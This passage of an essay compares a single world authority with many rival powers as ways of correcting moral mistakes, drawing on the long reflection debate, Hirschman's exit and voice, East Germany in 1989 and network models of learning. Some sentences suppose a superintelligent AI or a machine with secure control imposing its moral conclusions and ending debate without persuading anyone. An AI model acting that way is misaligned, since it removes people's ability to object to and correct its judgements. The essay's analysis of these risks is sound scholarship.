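MacAskill and Moorhouse think the agreement people already have is weak evidence that they will keep agreeing. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ultimate aims all want them. Once everybody has plenty of both, those aims would lead them to want different things. Someone who cares only about pleasure might want to turn life into undifferentiated bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying preferences would see little point in a being with hardly any preferences left. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a revelation during a federal campaign against the practice,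 and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

They compare moral reflection, which humanity has done little of so far, to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and go ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. They also tend to drift apart if they walk randomly. If each takes *n* one-metre steps in random directions, the typical distance between them is about √(2*n*) metres, which is 14 metres after a hundred steps and 1.4 kilometres after a million.

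This picture assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. A moral truth that people could discover might draw them together, and superintelligent advisers might help them find it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such advisers to clear up many factual mistakes and errors of logic. But people could start from different values, choose advisers with different training and personalities, or forbid their advisers to question a favourite belief.

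Their main argument covers both the case where moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks and the case where they don't. If they do, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, even alien, and they might not act on it. If believing that something is wrong automatically makes people want to avoid it, they have a reason not to find out what is wrong, much as people dislike lectures about giving to charity. If belief has no such effect, they may accept the truth and do nothing, like those who agree that they should give to charity but never do.

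If there are no such facts, and what is good depends on what each person would value after reflection, different people have little reason to reach the same conclusions. To do so, even two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and pain matter would have to agree on which of countless possible experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. They would also have to reflect in the same way, giving the same weight to their intuitions and being willing to move equally far from their original views.

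The second half of this argument is more convincing than the first. To support the first, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest would surely have been baffled, but people today understand the idea easily. A long reflection would give people many generations to get used to a strange truth.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are also asking whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which they consider a very narrow target. Correcting a single mistake requires much less agreement. Two people with incompatible theories of pleasure can both see that a hen should not spend its life in a cage. The argument therefore weakens Ord's hope for a final answer more than it weakens the hope that a singleton might fix its worst mistakes one at a time. But MacAskill and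 Moorhouse also observe that many past reforms came about because the victims organised and protested. Hens don't do this, and neither would artificial minds designed to enjoy servitude.

If people's moral views do not converge, they can compromise. For instance, those with ordinary ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a utilitarian minority, so each group would get almost everything it wanted. A singleton could enforce the bargain. It might also prevent extortion, where one group threatens to do something terrible, such as mistreating animals, to get concessions from those who care about them.

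But a small ruling group makes a good compromise less likely, because the right view may have nobody to bargain for it. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the right view and act on it. A council of twenty people chosen at random would have about a 2 percent chance of including one of them, while a world of eight billion people would have eight million. Even with broad participation, though, a majority could ban things that matter only to a minority.

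Some people will not want to reflect at all. MacAskill hopes that if any values come to guide the future, they will be open-minded and "morally exploratory". Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that this does not take entrenched disagreement seriously. Real pluralism means tolerating closed-minded people who are averse to moral risk, and Schliesser expects them to resist anyone who acts as humanity's legislator without their consent. A singleton would have to either force them to take part, suppressing dissent for the sake of open debate, or leave them alone and give up on a conclusion that everyone shares.

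### What it would take to stop irreversible change

Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, thinks the whole plan is a mistake. He observes that irreversible change is ordinary. Many small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to changes that a society could undo only with enormous effort. For example, nobody voted to rebuild the world's cities around the car. To prevent such changes for centuries, an authority would have to interfere with daily life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson says that such an authority really would deserve the name "world government".

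Ord says this criticism attacks a straw man. In his account, the long reflection would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, and only until people had found that the risk was low, made a safer version or established that the risk was unavoidable. In the comments on Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), one defender likewise argues that a society could make changes that were very hard to reverse, so long as they were reversible in principle. The reply was that whether a change is reversible depends on how much difficulty is acceptable in undoing it, and that if any amount is acceptable, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible.

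Ord's narrower version avoids the charge of freezing the whole world, but it still requires somebody to decide which technologies are radical and to stop everyone from developing them, including people who disagree with the list. This takes less control than a singleton needs, though it would require inspectors in a great many places.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib have a different objection, based on economic growth. Their paper *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets and democracy as the best way to run even the far future. They calculate that with growth of 3 percent a year, output would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years, which is enough to transform a society. A 200-year reflection meant to come before radical change would therefore have to block even modest growth.

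At a lower growth rate of 0.35 percent a year, output would only double in 200 years. But over MacAskill's 10,000 years, growth of just 0.1 percent a year would multiply output about 22,000 times, so a reflection of that length would need an economy that had practically stopped growing.

Goldstein and Salib are right if reflection has to come before all radical change. But Ord only wants it to come before a few irreversible decisions, and an economy can grow for a long time through better medicines and cheaper houses, which require no such decisions. Growth would still make those decisions more tempting, since a society 360 times richer could launch starships with a tiny share of its budget.

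Goldstein and Salib also consider a friendlier reading, on which liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries and constantly revise their values through elections and markets, and they ask what proponents of the long reflection want to add. Ord's answer would presumably be the delay, since Ord describes the aim as avoiding cutting this process short. Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who similarly doubts that reflection has to be a separate phase and suggests that it might continue into the deep future, taking up new questions as they arise. If that is right, a single long pause would not be enough, and a civilization would need to stay able to change its mind.

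### Who could overrule an authority that stops reflecting

One risk is that the reflection never ends. Hanson fears that people would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. Some who replied to Hanson accept the danger but consider a static society better than extinction, and note that most of human history was fairly static.

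Dai worries about the opposite failure, that people would stop too early out of overconfidence. No voting rule protects against both failures. Suppose ten blocs must decide whether to end the reflection, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of voting to end it. If all ten must agree, the motion passes about 11 percent of the time. If six are enough, it passes about 97 percent of the time, whether the blocs have found the right answer or are just tired of looking.

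In a divided world, a power that stopped reflecting too soon would commit only itself to its current views, unless it then conquered the rest. Under a singleton, any correction would have to come from within. Voters in a world republic could remove officials who had shut down the debate, but nobody could overrule the voters if they lost interest themselves. A dictator or a machine with secure control could end the debate without having to persuade voters.

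The same problem arises earlier, when the authority is set up. *Long reflection*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the criticism that making humanity safe would itself involve irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds, the very decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. Founding a single world authority could be the most irreversible of these. People would have to choose its constitution with the values they have now, before the centuries of thought meant to improve those values.

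### Letting an AI do the reflecting

Goldstein and Salib imagine a superintelligent AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour, so that nobody has to hold back the economy while waiting. They ask what would happen if its conclusions were very different from what people believe. Forcing society to obey would be illiberal. The AI could instead publish its proposals and defend them like anybody else, but they suspect this would have little effect, because it might struggle to convince people of such unfamiliar ideals.

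MacAskill's answer in 2018 was close to the liberal option. An AI would supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience that bear on moral questions, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. They might hand over more decisions gradually, maybe over a very long time. MacAskill thought it would be "quite a reckless thing" to tell machines to figure out what is right and then do it.

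Goldstein and Salib may be too pessimistic about mere proposals. The first people to argue against slavery couldn't impose their view either, and most people who heard their ideas must have thought them eccentric. An AI could at least answer every objection patiently and in any language. But however quickly the AI did its own thinking, persuading billions of people would take years or generations, so most of the wait it was supposed to remove would remain.

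A singleton could quickly impose the AI's conclusions everywhere at once. Hens might be out of their cages within months if the AI had reasoned well, but the singleton would impose a mistake just as quickly. People who could see what was wrong would have no standing to object, because the singleton would already have decided that the AI's judgement was better than theirs.

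## What rivals and exits do for a society that has gone wrong

Bostrom lists five ways in which other states can limit the damage when a state today forces a mistaken policy on its own people. They may overtake it if it stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. They may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, technology and science from abroad may filter in, and a more flourishing society may inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom adds that none of this would help against a bad singleton.

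### Losing ground to a rival

Falling behind mostly helps a society with the first step of correction, noticing that something is wrong. Even rulers who control the newspapers can't easily ignore a neighbour's better weapons and fuller shops. Visible failure can also help a society adopt a correction, because it embarrasses the officials who defended the old policy. *Leaving Socialism Behind* (Berman, 2025) treats the crowds of East Germans who poured into West Berlin on 9 November 1989 as evidence that communist rule and its socialist economy had failed. Without West Germany as a comparison, it would have been much harder to judge how well East Germany ought to have been doing.

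Competition from rivals corrects a mistake only if the mistake makes a society weaker. A bad economic system nearly always does, but cruelty may not. Keeping hens in cages, for example, will not cause a country to fall behind its rivals. A government that is falling behind can also wrongly blame a minority or a recent reform.

People under a bad world authority could grow poorer for centuries without seeing a richer society elsewhere. They could still compare their lives with those of their ancestors if the authority kept honest records.

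### Intervention from outside

Foreign force can bring about the third and fourth steps in a society that has not taken the first two. When the Allies defeated Germany in 1945, they shut the camps, freed the prisoners and put some of the people responsible on trial without waiting for the Germans to change their minds.

An intervening power has to be strong enough to win, willing to bear the losses, and right about the moral question. Nuclear weapons have made the first condition hard to meet. Nobody could now defeat and occupy a nuclear power, as the Allies did Germany, without putting their own cities at risk.

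The last condition often fails. Communist governments took power across Eastern Europe in the 1940s "under Soviet auspices", according to *Demise of the Soviet Bloc*, which describes intense popular opposition to them almost everywhere. People rose up in Czechoslovakia and East Germany in 1953 and in Poland and Hungary in 1956. In 1968 Czechoslovakia's own leaders began the Prague Spring, a popular programme of reforms that included a freer press. That August the Soviet Union, a stronger neighbour, sent in tanks and stopped the society from correcting itself.

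Intervention can therefore overturn good institutions as well as bad ones. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a study of how long institutions could last with the help of advanced AI, puts foreign intervention first among past sources of instability. A singleton would face no foreign intervention, which would protect a decent world republic as much as a tyranny. But a province that reformed itself ahead of the centre would be in Czechoslovakia's position, and the centre could crush its reforms without having to consider how other powers might react.

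### Ideas and examples from abroad

Foreign ideas help most with the second step, because people who have come to doubt a practice still need something to replace it, and other societies may already have worked out an alternative. Foreign technology can make the third step easier. If somebody invented a good substitute for eggs, for instance, every country could more easily stop caging hens, whatever its government's views on animal welfare.

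Ideas need a channel that the government cannot close. Most East Germans could watch West German television at home, and their government could do little to stop them. West Germany was also an unusually persuasive example. Its people spoke the same language and had lived under the same government until 1945, so East Germans could hardly attribute the differences between the two countries to climate or national character. A real example is also better than any book at answering the objection that a reform could never work.

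Rulers learn from examples too. In 1989 East Germany's leaders praised the Chinese government for crushing the student protests in Beijing, and many East German demonstrators feared the same fate.

A tolerant singleton could preserve much of this by letting its regions publish and do what they liked. Under an intolerant one, there would be no foreign country where a banned book could be printed, and after a few generations nobody alive would have seen another way of doing things.

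### Kant on separate states and universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant faced the same choice in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where his main concern was war. He thought that, in theory, states should do what individuals do when they accept common laws, and form a state of nations that would grow until it included everyone. But states did not want this, so Kant settled for an alliance to prevent war, while admitting that hostilities could break out again at any time.

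Kant rejects a universal monarchy, in which one power outgrows the others and absorbs them. He prefers separate states, even though states with no law above them live in a condition of war. His first reason is that laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, so a universal monarchy would turn into a "soulless despotism", choke the seeds of good, and finally collapse into anarchy. His second is that despotism brings peace by weakening everybody, whereas rival states can reach peace by balancing one another while all remain strong. He expected differences of language and religion to keep nations apart, and trade and the growth of culture to bring them gradually to agreement.

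The first reason is weaker now than it was in 1795, when an order from London took months to reach India. A modern government can watch a distant province as closely as its own capital. Bostrom suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. If so, a despotic one would not collapse into anarchy as Kant expected, which would be worse, because a collapse would at least give people another chance.

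The second reason, which does not depend on distance, is that the forces a despot would have to weaken include the critics who might notice a moral mistake. Kant also thought that holding power inevitably spoils the free judgement of reason, so he wanted rulers to let philosophers speak in public. In a Europe of many states, a philosopher whose king disagreed could at least hope that another king would listen.

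### Leaving and complaining

Of the five items on Bostrom's list, emigration has the best-developed theory. The economist Albert Hirschman set it out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a school or a state can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice).

*Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism* explains the difference with the example of a brand of soggy cornflakes. A customer could write a letter of complaint, but it is easier to buy another brand, and no great harm follows. Railways and governments are different, because the people in charge may not know how to improve unless somebody tells them, and nobody will if all the dissatisfied customers leave.

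The threat of leaving strengthens voice, because managers listen more carefully to people they might lose, but actual leaving can weaken it, because the first to go are often the people who care most about quality and would have complained the loudest. When parents who might have fought for a better public school move their children to a private one, officials may welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman also warned that having an exit can "atrophy the development of the art of voice". Protest takes practice, and people are reluctant to start a movement if they expect others to leave it.

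Loyalty keeps people in place longer than self-interest would. This gives voice, or protest from within, time to work, and it makes a threat to leave more alarming. Exit therefore helps reform most when people are free to leave but slow to do so.

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach expressed this mathematically in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. In the model, leaving is costly, and leaders can prevent it by choosing a better policy. Voice, the members' ability to help set that policy, is also costly, but it gives them a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves.

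Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a doctor's work is worth 100, which the doctor and the government divide between them. The doctor could earn 60 abroad, but moving would cost 20, so leaving is worth 40. A government that wants the doctor to stay must therefore offer at least 40, even if the doctor has no political say. That leaves 60 to bargain over. If doctors are organised well enough to win half of it, each gets 70, minus the cost of organising. Now suppose the government builds a wall that raises the cost of leaving to 60, so that leaving is worth nothing. The minimum it must offer falls from 40 to 0, and an organised doctor gets only half of the full 100, which is 50, again minus the cost of organising. Both the organised and the unorganised doctor are worse off, even though neither would have left without the wall.

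In this example, a person's bargaining power comes from being useful to the government, so a pensioner who costs the state money gains none by threatening to leave. Being right about a moral question does not make a person's threat more effective.

Governments can also respond to emigration in different ways. Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, observed that heavy emigration came to look like a threat to the existence of both Ireland and East Germany. Ireland responded by trying to develop its economy, while East Germany built a wall. In Hirschman's view, a small modern state can keep its people by offering them public goods.

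Hirschman had personal reasons to think about those who stay behind. Heins (2020) quotes a preface in which Hirschman recalls that he and most other young Jews left Germany after Hitler took power, and that the community they left was severely weakened. He suspected that the book truly came from repressed guilt, although the guilt seemed "intellectually absurd" because effective protest was no longer possible whether one left or stayed. In a case like that, emigration does nothing to correct the society, but it doesn't weaken protest either, since protest could not have succeeded. An exit is still worth having because it saves the lives of the critics who leave.

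### East Germany before and during 1989

For most of East Germany's forty years, exit and voice worked against each other. Millions of people left for the West before the government closed the border in Berlin in 1961, and many of them would have been its natural opponents. From 1962 to 1988, the state still let carefully chosen people leave, an average of 25,000 a year.

*How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) examines a random sample of more than 500 applications to leave, which filled over 20,000 pages in the state archives. Active opponents of the regime were more likely to get permission, but also more likely to face surveillance or prison for having applied. Pensioners found it easier to leave and professionals found it harder, as one would expect if the government wanted to keep the workers it needed.

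Michel and colleagues explain the combination of reward and punishment as a way of using exit to get rid of voice. By letting them go, the government got a more loyal population without having to buy off its opponents or lock them up for ever. But if opposition had been an easy way to get to the West, people with no interest in politics would have taken it up too. Punishment ensured that only the most determined opponents saw the process through.

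It worked less well over time. In late 1983 the government gave in to foreign pressure and relaxed its rules, and another 65,200 people left. Crime fell in the places that lost the most people, partly because would-be emigrants had been breaking the law to force the state to expel them. A few years later, though, more people from those same places were trying to cross the border illegally. They had seen that defying the state could get their neighbours out. Officials estimated in an internal government report that each permitted exit produced one or two new applicants.

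Then reformers in Hungary removed their country's border controls, and East Germans began to leave through Hungary in large numbers. Returning to the theory, Hirschman (1993) explained that exit and voice, which people had mostly experienced as alternatives, now combined to bring down the regime.

In Leipzig, people waiting for permission to leave gathered outside a church and chanted "We want out". On 4 September, according to passages from Hirschman in *Albert Hirschman on liberalism and nationalism*, one person shouted back "I'm staying here". A week later a crowd was shouting "We're staying here". The two groups were somewhat hostile at first but eventually merged under the slogan "We are the people". In Dresden, the police brutally cleared the station of people trying to leave the country, which set off riots and demonstrations. Within five days the crowd had gone from trying to leave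 to appointing a group of twenty representatives.

The political scientist Lohmann recounts that the Leipzig demonstrations took place on thirteen consecutive Mondays from 25 September, and that the largest, on 6 November, drew more than 300,000 people. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later.

Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point, which let them gather without a leader. This helps explain why exit had different effects at different times. In 1984 people mostly left quietly, and each departure removed a critic. When people left publicly in 1989, those who stayed could see how many others were unhappy and how little the state could do about it. Once the border was open, exit seems to have gone back to mainly removing critics, and the crowds shrank by about half.

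East Germany was an unusually favourable case. Its people had a larger, richer neighbour that shared their language and treated them as citizens. Hungary opened a border they could not have opened themselves, and the Soviet Union held back the troops it had used against earlier revolts. The dissidents who wanted a better East Germany did not get one, because the state ceased to exist within a year. Protest inside the country was essential, but it probably would have failed if the outside world had stayed as it was in 1968.

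### Neighbours who do more harm than good

Some societies would be better off without their neighbours. Kant wrote that Europe's commercial states treated visiting foreign lands as equivalent to conquering them. In India they brought in soldiers under the pretence of trade, oppressed the inhabitants, and spread war and famine. *Perpetual Peace* therefore praises China and Japan for restricting such visitors. Japan admitted no Europeans except the Dutch, and kept them apart from the inhabitants.

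A society that closes itself off from predatory neighbours also keeps out books and examples, so it may have to choose between its independence and much of what it could learn from abroad. Bostrom's mechanisms can therefore interfere with each other, because the threat of intervention gives a government a good reason to cut off the flow of ideas.

Having rivals also gives a bad government a good excuse for repression. East Germany's rulers called the Berlin Wall an "anti-fascist protection rampart", as if it had been built to keep enemies out. Governments that are at war, or afraid of it, can easily treat critics as traitors, and many citizens will agree. A singleton would have no foreign enemy to use in this way, but it might still accuse its critics of plotting to break up the world state, and people who remembered the wars before unification would probably take the charge seriously.

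### Those who cannot leave

Emigrants need another country to admit them as well as permission to leave their own. Even Kant's law of world citizenship gives strangers only a right to visit, not to settle, and it lets a country turn them away as long as this does not cause their destruction. People who are poor, ill or in prison may be unable to use an open border, and they are often the ones whom a society treats worst. Slave owners, for example, were free to emigrate, while the people they enslaved were not.

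Farmed animals cannot leave either, but their owners can, and an egg producer who moves abroad to avoid a ban on cages uses exit to escape correction. People who will be born in a hundred years also have no vote and cannot threaten to move, although they may have to live with the results of what today's governments do to the climate. An emigrant can choose a better country for their own descendants, but nobody can do this for all future people if the damage is worldwide.

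Exit mostly protects adults with some money and skills. Hens need people to speak for them whether the world has one authority or many powers, and those people would be as free to argue in a world republic with free speech as they are now.

### When every power makes the same mistake

Competition among the European powers did not stop them from enslaving people. Kant observed that they counted the inhabitants of America and parts of Africa as nothing while making a great show of their piety. He also wrote that the Sugar Islands, the site of "the most refined and cruel slavery", yielded no real revenue and were useful only indirectly, because they supplied sailors for war fleets. He was wrong about the revenue, but his remark about sailors points to a real problem. If a cruel practice helps each power fight the others, their rivalry gives them a reason to keep it.

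The number of powers is a poor guide to how well they can check one another. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 70 percent chance of making a certain mistake. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten make it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, so there will almost certainly be at least one good example. Now suppose some common cause, such as a profitable technology or a shared religion, has a 50 percent chance of leading all ten into the mistake, and that otherwise each has an independent 40 percent chance of making it. Each power still has a 70 percent chance of being wrong, but the chance that all ten are wrong is now just over 50 percent.

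Critics can live inside the guilty societies, as Kant did in Europe, though Prussia had no sugar colonies to defend in 1795. But if no power has given up the practice, dissidents cannot move to a place where people already agree with them. In a multipolar world they still need to convert only one power to create an example for the rest, whereas under a singleton they would have to win over the central authority or get its permission to try something different in one place.

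### Moving between the provinces of a singleton

A singleton would leave people no other country to move to, but it could try to make up for this by letting them move freely between its provinces. For mistakes that a province makes by itself, this might work better than what people have today, because most of the world's people cannot settle in a better-governed country that will not admit them. If a world republic gave everyone the right to live anywhere, a province that treated its inhabitants badly would risk losing them, including many who have no hope of a visa now.

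The arrangement does nothing about the central government's own mistakes. If world law permits battery cages or forbids a religion, moving to another province changes nothing. The central government also decides whether people can keep moving between provinces. About two-thirds of autocracies in recent years have controlled who may leave, according to Michel and colleagues, through exit visas, no-travel lists or other restrictions, mostly on passports. Very few democracies do this, so a liberal world republic might well keep its promise of free movement. But a government is most likely to restrict movement when many people want to leave, which is also when they most need to.

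Outsiders have sometimes pushed closed states to let people leave. Michel and colleagues mention an American law of 1974 that made trade relations with socialist countries depend on freer emigration. Foreign pressure led East Germany to relax its emigration rules in 1983, and Hungary's decision to open its border with Austria in 1989 made the Berlin Wall much less effective. A world authority that sealed off one of its provinces would face no trade sanctions, and it would control every other border as well.

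The United States before the Civil War shows the difference between the two kinds of exit, moving within a country and leaving it. A person who escaped from slavery in Virginia could cross into a free state such as Pennsylvania. But the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made federal officials responsible for sending runaways back and punished anyone who helped them. Northern states were no longer a safe refuge, even though their own laws forbade slavery. Thousands of people went on to Canada, where American law did not apply. A constitution could forbid a world government to pass such an act, and some proposed frameworks would guarantee a right of exit this way, but the guarantee would be useful only if somebody could enforce it against that government.

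## Trying out different values in parallel

Canada could shelter people who fled American slavery because its own laws already forbade slavery. A multipolar world has more places where people might settle on better values, and its defenders often think of its societies as parallel experiments. How useful these experiments are depends on how much the societies differ and on how the others respond when one of them finds better values.

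### Ten societies and one

Suppose that in each generation a society has a 10 percent chance of finding and adopting the correction for a particular mistake in its values. A singleton that works like one large society also has a 10 percent chance. The chance that ten independent societies all miss the correction is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one finds and adopts it is about 65 percent.

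At first, trying different values in parallel helps no more people on average than a singleton would. If the ten societies are equally large, on average one of them will find the correction, and a tenth of the world's people will live under it. The singleton has a one in ten chance of finding the correction and applying it to everyone. The expected share of people helped is 10 percent either way, and so is the expected share of hens freed from their cages.

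The advantage comes from societies copying one another. Let *s* be the chance that a society which missed the correction copies it from one that found it. The expected share of people living under the better view is then 0.10 + 0.55*s*, where 0.55 is the chance that a given society misses the correction while some other society finds it. The share is 10 percent if no society that missed the correction copies it, 38 percent if half do, and 65 percent if all do.

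Errors can spread in the same way. If each society also has a 5 percent chance per generation of adopting an attractive new error, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten will. Copying therefore helps only if corrections spread more easily or last longer than errors.

A singleton can make up for having fewer chances by waiting. After ten generations, it too has a 65 percent chance of having found the correction, provided its rulers stay as open-minded as they were at the start. But it takes ten generations on average to find the correction, or 250 years if a generation lasts 25, while the first of the ten societies to find it takes about 38 years on average.

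The comparison may be unfair to the singleton, which has ten times as many potential critics as each separate society. Suppose it lets ten regions experiment as freely as the ten societies do, and its central government has some chance of extending a region's discovery to everyone. The same formula then applies, with that chance in place of *s*, so the singleton does as well on average as the ten powers if its centre is as likely to adopt a discovery as separate societies are to copy one. If the centre adopts half of the discoveries and forbids the rest, the expected share falls from 38 to 33 percent.

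### Societies that share a culture

The 65 percent figure assumes that the ten societies search independently. But they might share a culture that is open to the new idea in only half of all generations, with each society having a 20 percent chance of finding the correction when the culture is open and no chance otherwise. Each society's overall chance is then still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 65 to 45 percent. If the culture is open in only one generation out of five, and each society then has a 50 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds drops to 20 percent. Ten societies that always think alike have a 10 percent chance, the same as the singleton. Hanson thinks the world's cultures have already become too similar.

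A shared culture also makes copying easier, because people who speak the same language can read each other's books. Ten fully independent societies that copy only a fifth of the time reach an expected share of 21 percent. Ten societies that copy four-fifths of the time, and share a culture that is open half the time, reach 38 percent. So independent societies can do worse than societies that share a culture, even though the independent ones make more discoveries.

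### Researchers who learn too quickly from each other

Philosophers of science have studied a similar trade-off with computer models. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, so only the last two try the new one.

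The new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it get mildly discouraging results. Each result would be one and a half times as likely if the new treatment were worse, so it multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. Once all four researchers have heard both results, even the most optimistic one's confidence has fallen from 66 to 46 percent. They all go back to the old treatment, which gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance that both results are discouraging is 16 percent. If the optimist had known only her own result, her confidence would have been about 56 percent and she would have tried the new treatment again.

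Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Bala and Goyal. The scientists either stood in a ring and heard only from their two neighbours, or all heard from one another. In 10,000 runs for each group size, scientists in the ring found the better treatment more often, but took much longer. Among all possible networks of three to six scientists, those with fewer links also tended to be more reliable. When the better treatment happened to give poor results, fewer scientists heard about them, so someone else kept trying it.

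In a real example from medicine, a 1954 study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had relied on a stain that shows the bacteria poorly. Two Australian doctors revived the idea about thirty years later, and it turned out to be right.

But Zollman's effect is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a much wider range of parameter values. In the original, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. With ten scientists and a new treatment that worked 51 percent of the time, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points, and at 52.5 percent it disappeared. The advantage also shrank as groups grew or gathered more data in each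 round.

The delay can be very long. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, while the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. If each round were a five-year policy trial, the ring would take nearly ten thousand years and the fully connected group a century.

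Moral questions might still fall in the narrow range where isolation helps, because the world has few major powers and they learn slowly from their reforms. But Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies than isolation. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, or everyone can demand more evidence before dropping it. They draw a more robust lesson from a second model, which Zollman published in 2010, that a community needs a variety of views for a while before it settles on one. In that model, either stubbornness or isolation could preserve the variety.

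These networks represent only who hears from whom, and include no government. Rival powers whose citizens all follow the same news resemble the fully connected group, while a singleton whose provinces rarely communicate resembles the ring. A singleton could also order one province to persist with an unpopular practice, if its rulers were willing to support something they expected to fail.

### Combining partial discoveries

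Many problems have thousands of possible solutions. Researchers picture these as a landscape in which height stands for quality and neighbouring points differ in a single detail. Anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the highest point if there is only one hill. But if there are many, a group that follows its most successful member may get stuck at the top of a low one, where all the nearby options are worse.

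David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated this in 2007. Each searcher copied a neighbour who was doing better, or tried a small change of its own if none was. Closely linked groups improved faster at first, but loosely linked ones ended up with better solutions. Zollman reviews this and later work in *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) and concludes that variety helps on hard problems and matters little on easy ones.

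Derex and Boyd (2016) tested the idea on people in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. Their subjects were 144 students in France, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* Groups of six tried to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each student started with six ingredients and had 72 attempts at combining three at a time. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient on one of two paths. After the third discovery on either path, a student needed the third discovery from the other path to go further.

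In half the groups, everyone saw the other five members' results after each attempt. In the other half, the students worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results until around the halfway point, when occasional visits between pairs began.

None of the twelve fully connected groups made both third-level discoveries, while seven of the twelve partly connected groups did, and all seven went on to combine them. If the connections had made no difference, all seven successes would have fallen among the partly connected groups only about once in 437 times. The fully connected groups were ahead early on but stopped improving after an average of 35 attempts. Students usually adopted a better ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so everyone was soon pursuing the same approach.

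Separating the pairs did not guarantee that they would try different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but after the visits everyone switched to the path that was ahead.

Derex and Boyd designed a problem that rewards combining two lines of work, and other problems may not. They discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which people searched a map for the most rewarding spot, and better-connected groups did better. Those players could jump anywhere, so they could leave a poor spot in one move. In real life, small isolated groups also lose skills, which could not happen in the laboratory. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) presents a later model in which an intermediate degree of fragmentation works best.

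Some moral corrections need this kind of combination. In Williams's dolphin example, correcting the mistake needed a philosopher, a scientist and an engineer. Similarly, one country might develop a good substitute for eggs while another works out how to find new jobs for poultry farmers, and a third could then do both. If every country instead copied the first one to make some progress, perhaps by building slightly larger cages, none of them might make either discovery.

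### Values do not come with a score

In all of these studies the researchers knew the right answer. Zollman's scientists see how often a treatment works, and the students saw a score after every attempt. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes how Hegselmann and Krause later added a "truth" to their well-known model of people averaging their opinions by designating one opinion as correct. Nobody can designate the correct value of a hen's life in the same way.

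A country that bans cages for hens can measure the price of eggs, the jobs lost and the hens' injuries. If the ban lowers people's welfare by 10 units and spares hens 1,000 units of suffering, a society that counts a hen's suffering at a thousandth of a person's will see a net loss of 9 units and call the ban a failure. A society that counts it at a fiftieth will see a net gain of 10 and call the ban a success. Both have read the data correctly, so more trials would make the figures more exact without resolving the disagreement.

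Asking the inhabitants whether they approve is not much better, because people tend to approve of what they grew up with. Two societies could treat animals in opposite ways, and 90 percent of the citizens in each could say they approve.

Trials can still settle the factual part of a moral dispute, such as whether a ban on cages would ruin farmers. Seeing uncaged hens may also change how much visitors think hens matter, though visiting a badly run farm might reverse that change.

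Agreement between societies can also be some evidence. Suppose a moral question has two possible answers, one of them right, and a society that thinks hard about it has a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly. If ten societies think about it independently and eight agree, the odds that the eight are right are 1.5⁶ to 1, a probability of about 92 percent. If the ten merely repeat what they learned from a common source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one society's answer. A singleton would have trouble getting independent answers, because its regions would develop under the same authority. The calculation also depends on there being a right answer and on thinking leading societies towards it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt.

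Copying is riskier when there is no score to show which option is best. The students could copy whoever had the best remedy, but a government that wants to copy a successful country will probably look at wealth or military strength, and may adopt that country's cruel practices along with its industry. Links that spread good ideas quickly also spread bad ones just as fast. Zollman points out that nobody can design the best online network without knowing which information is good.

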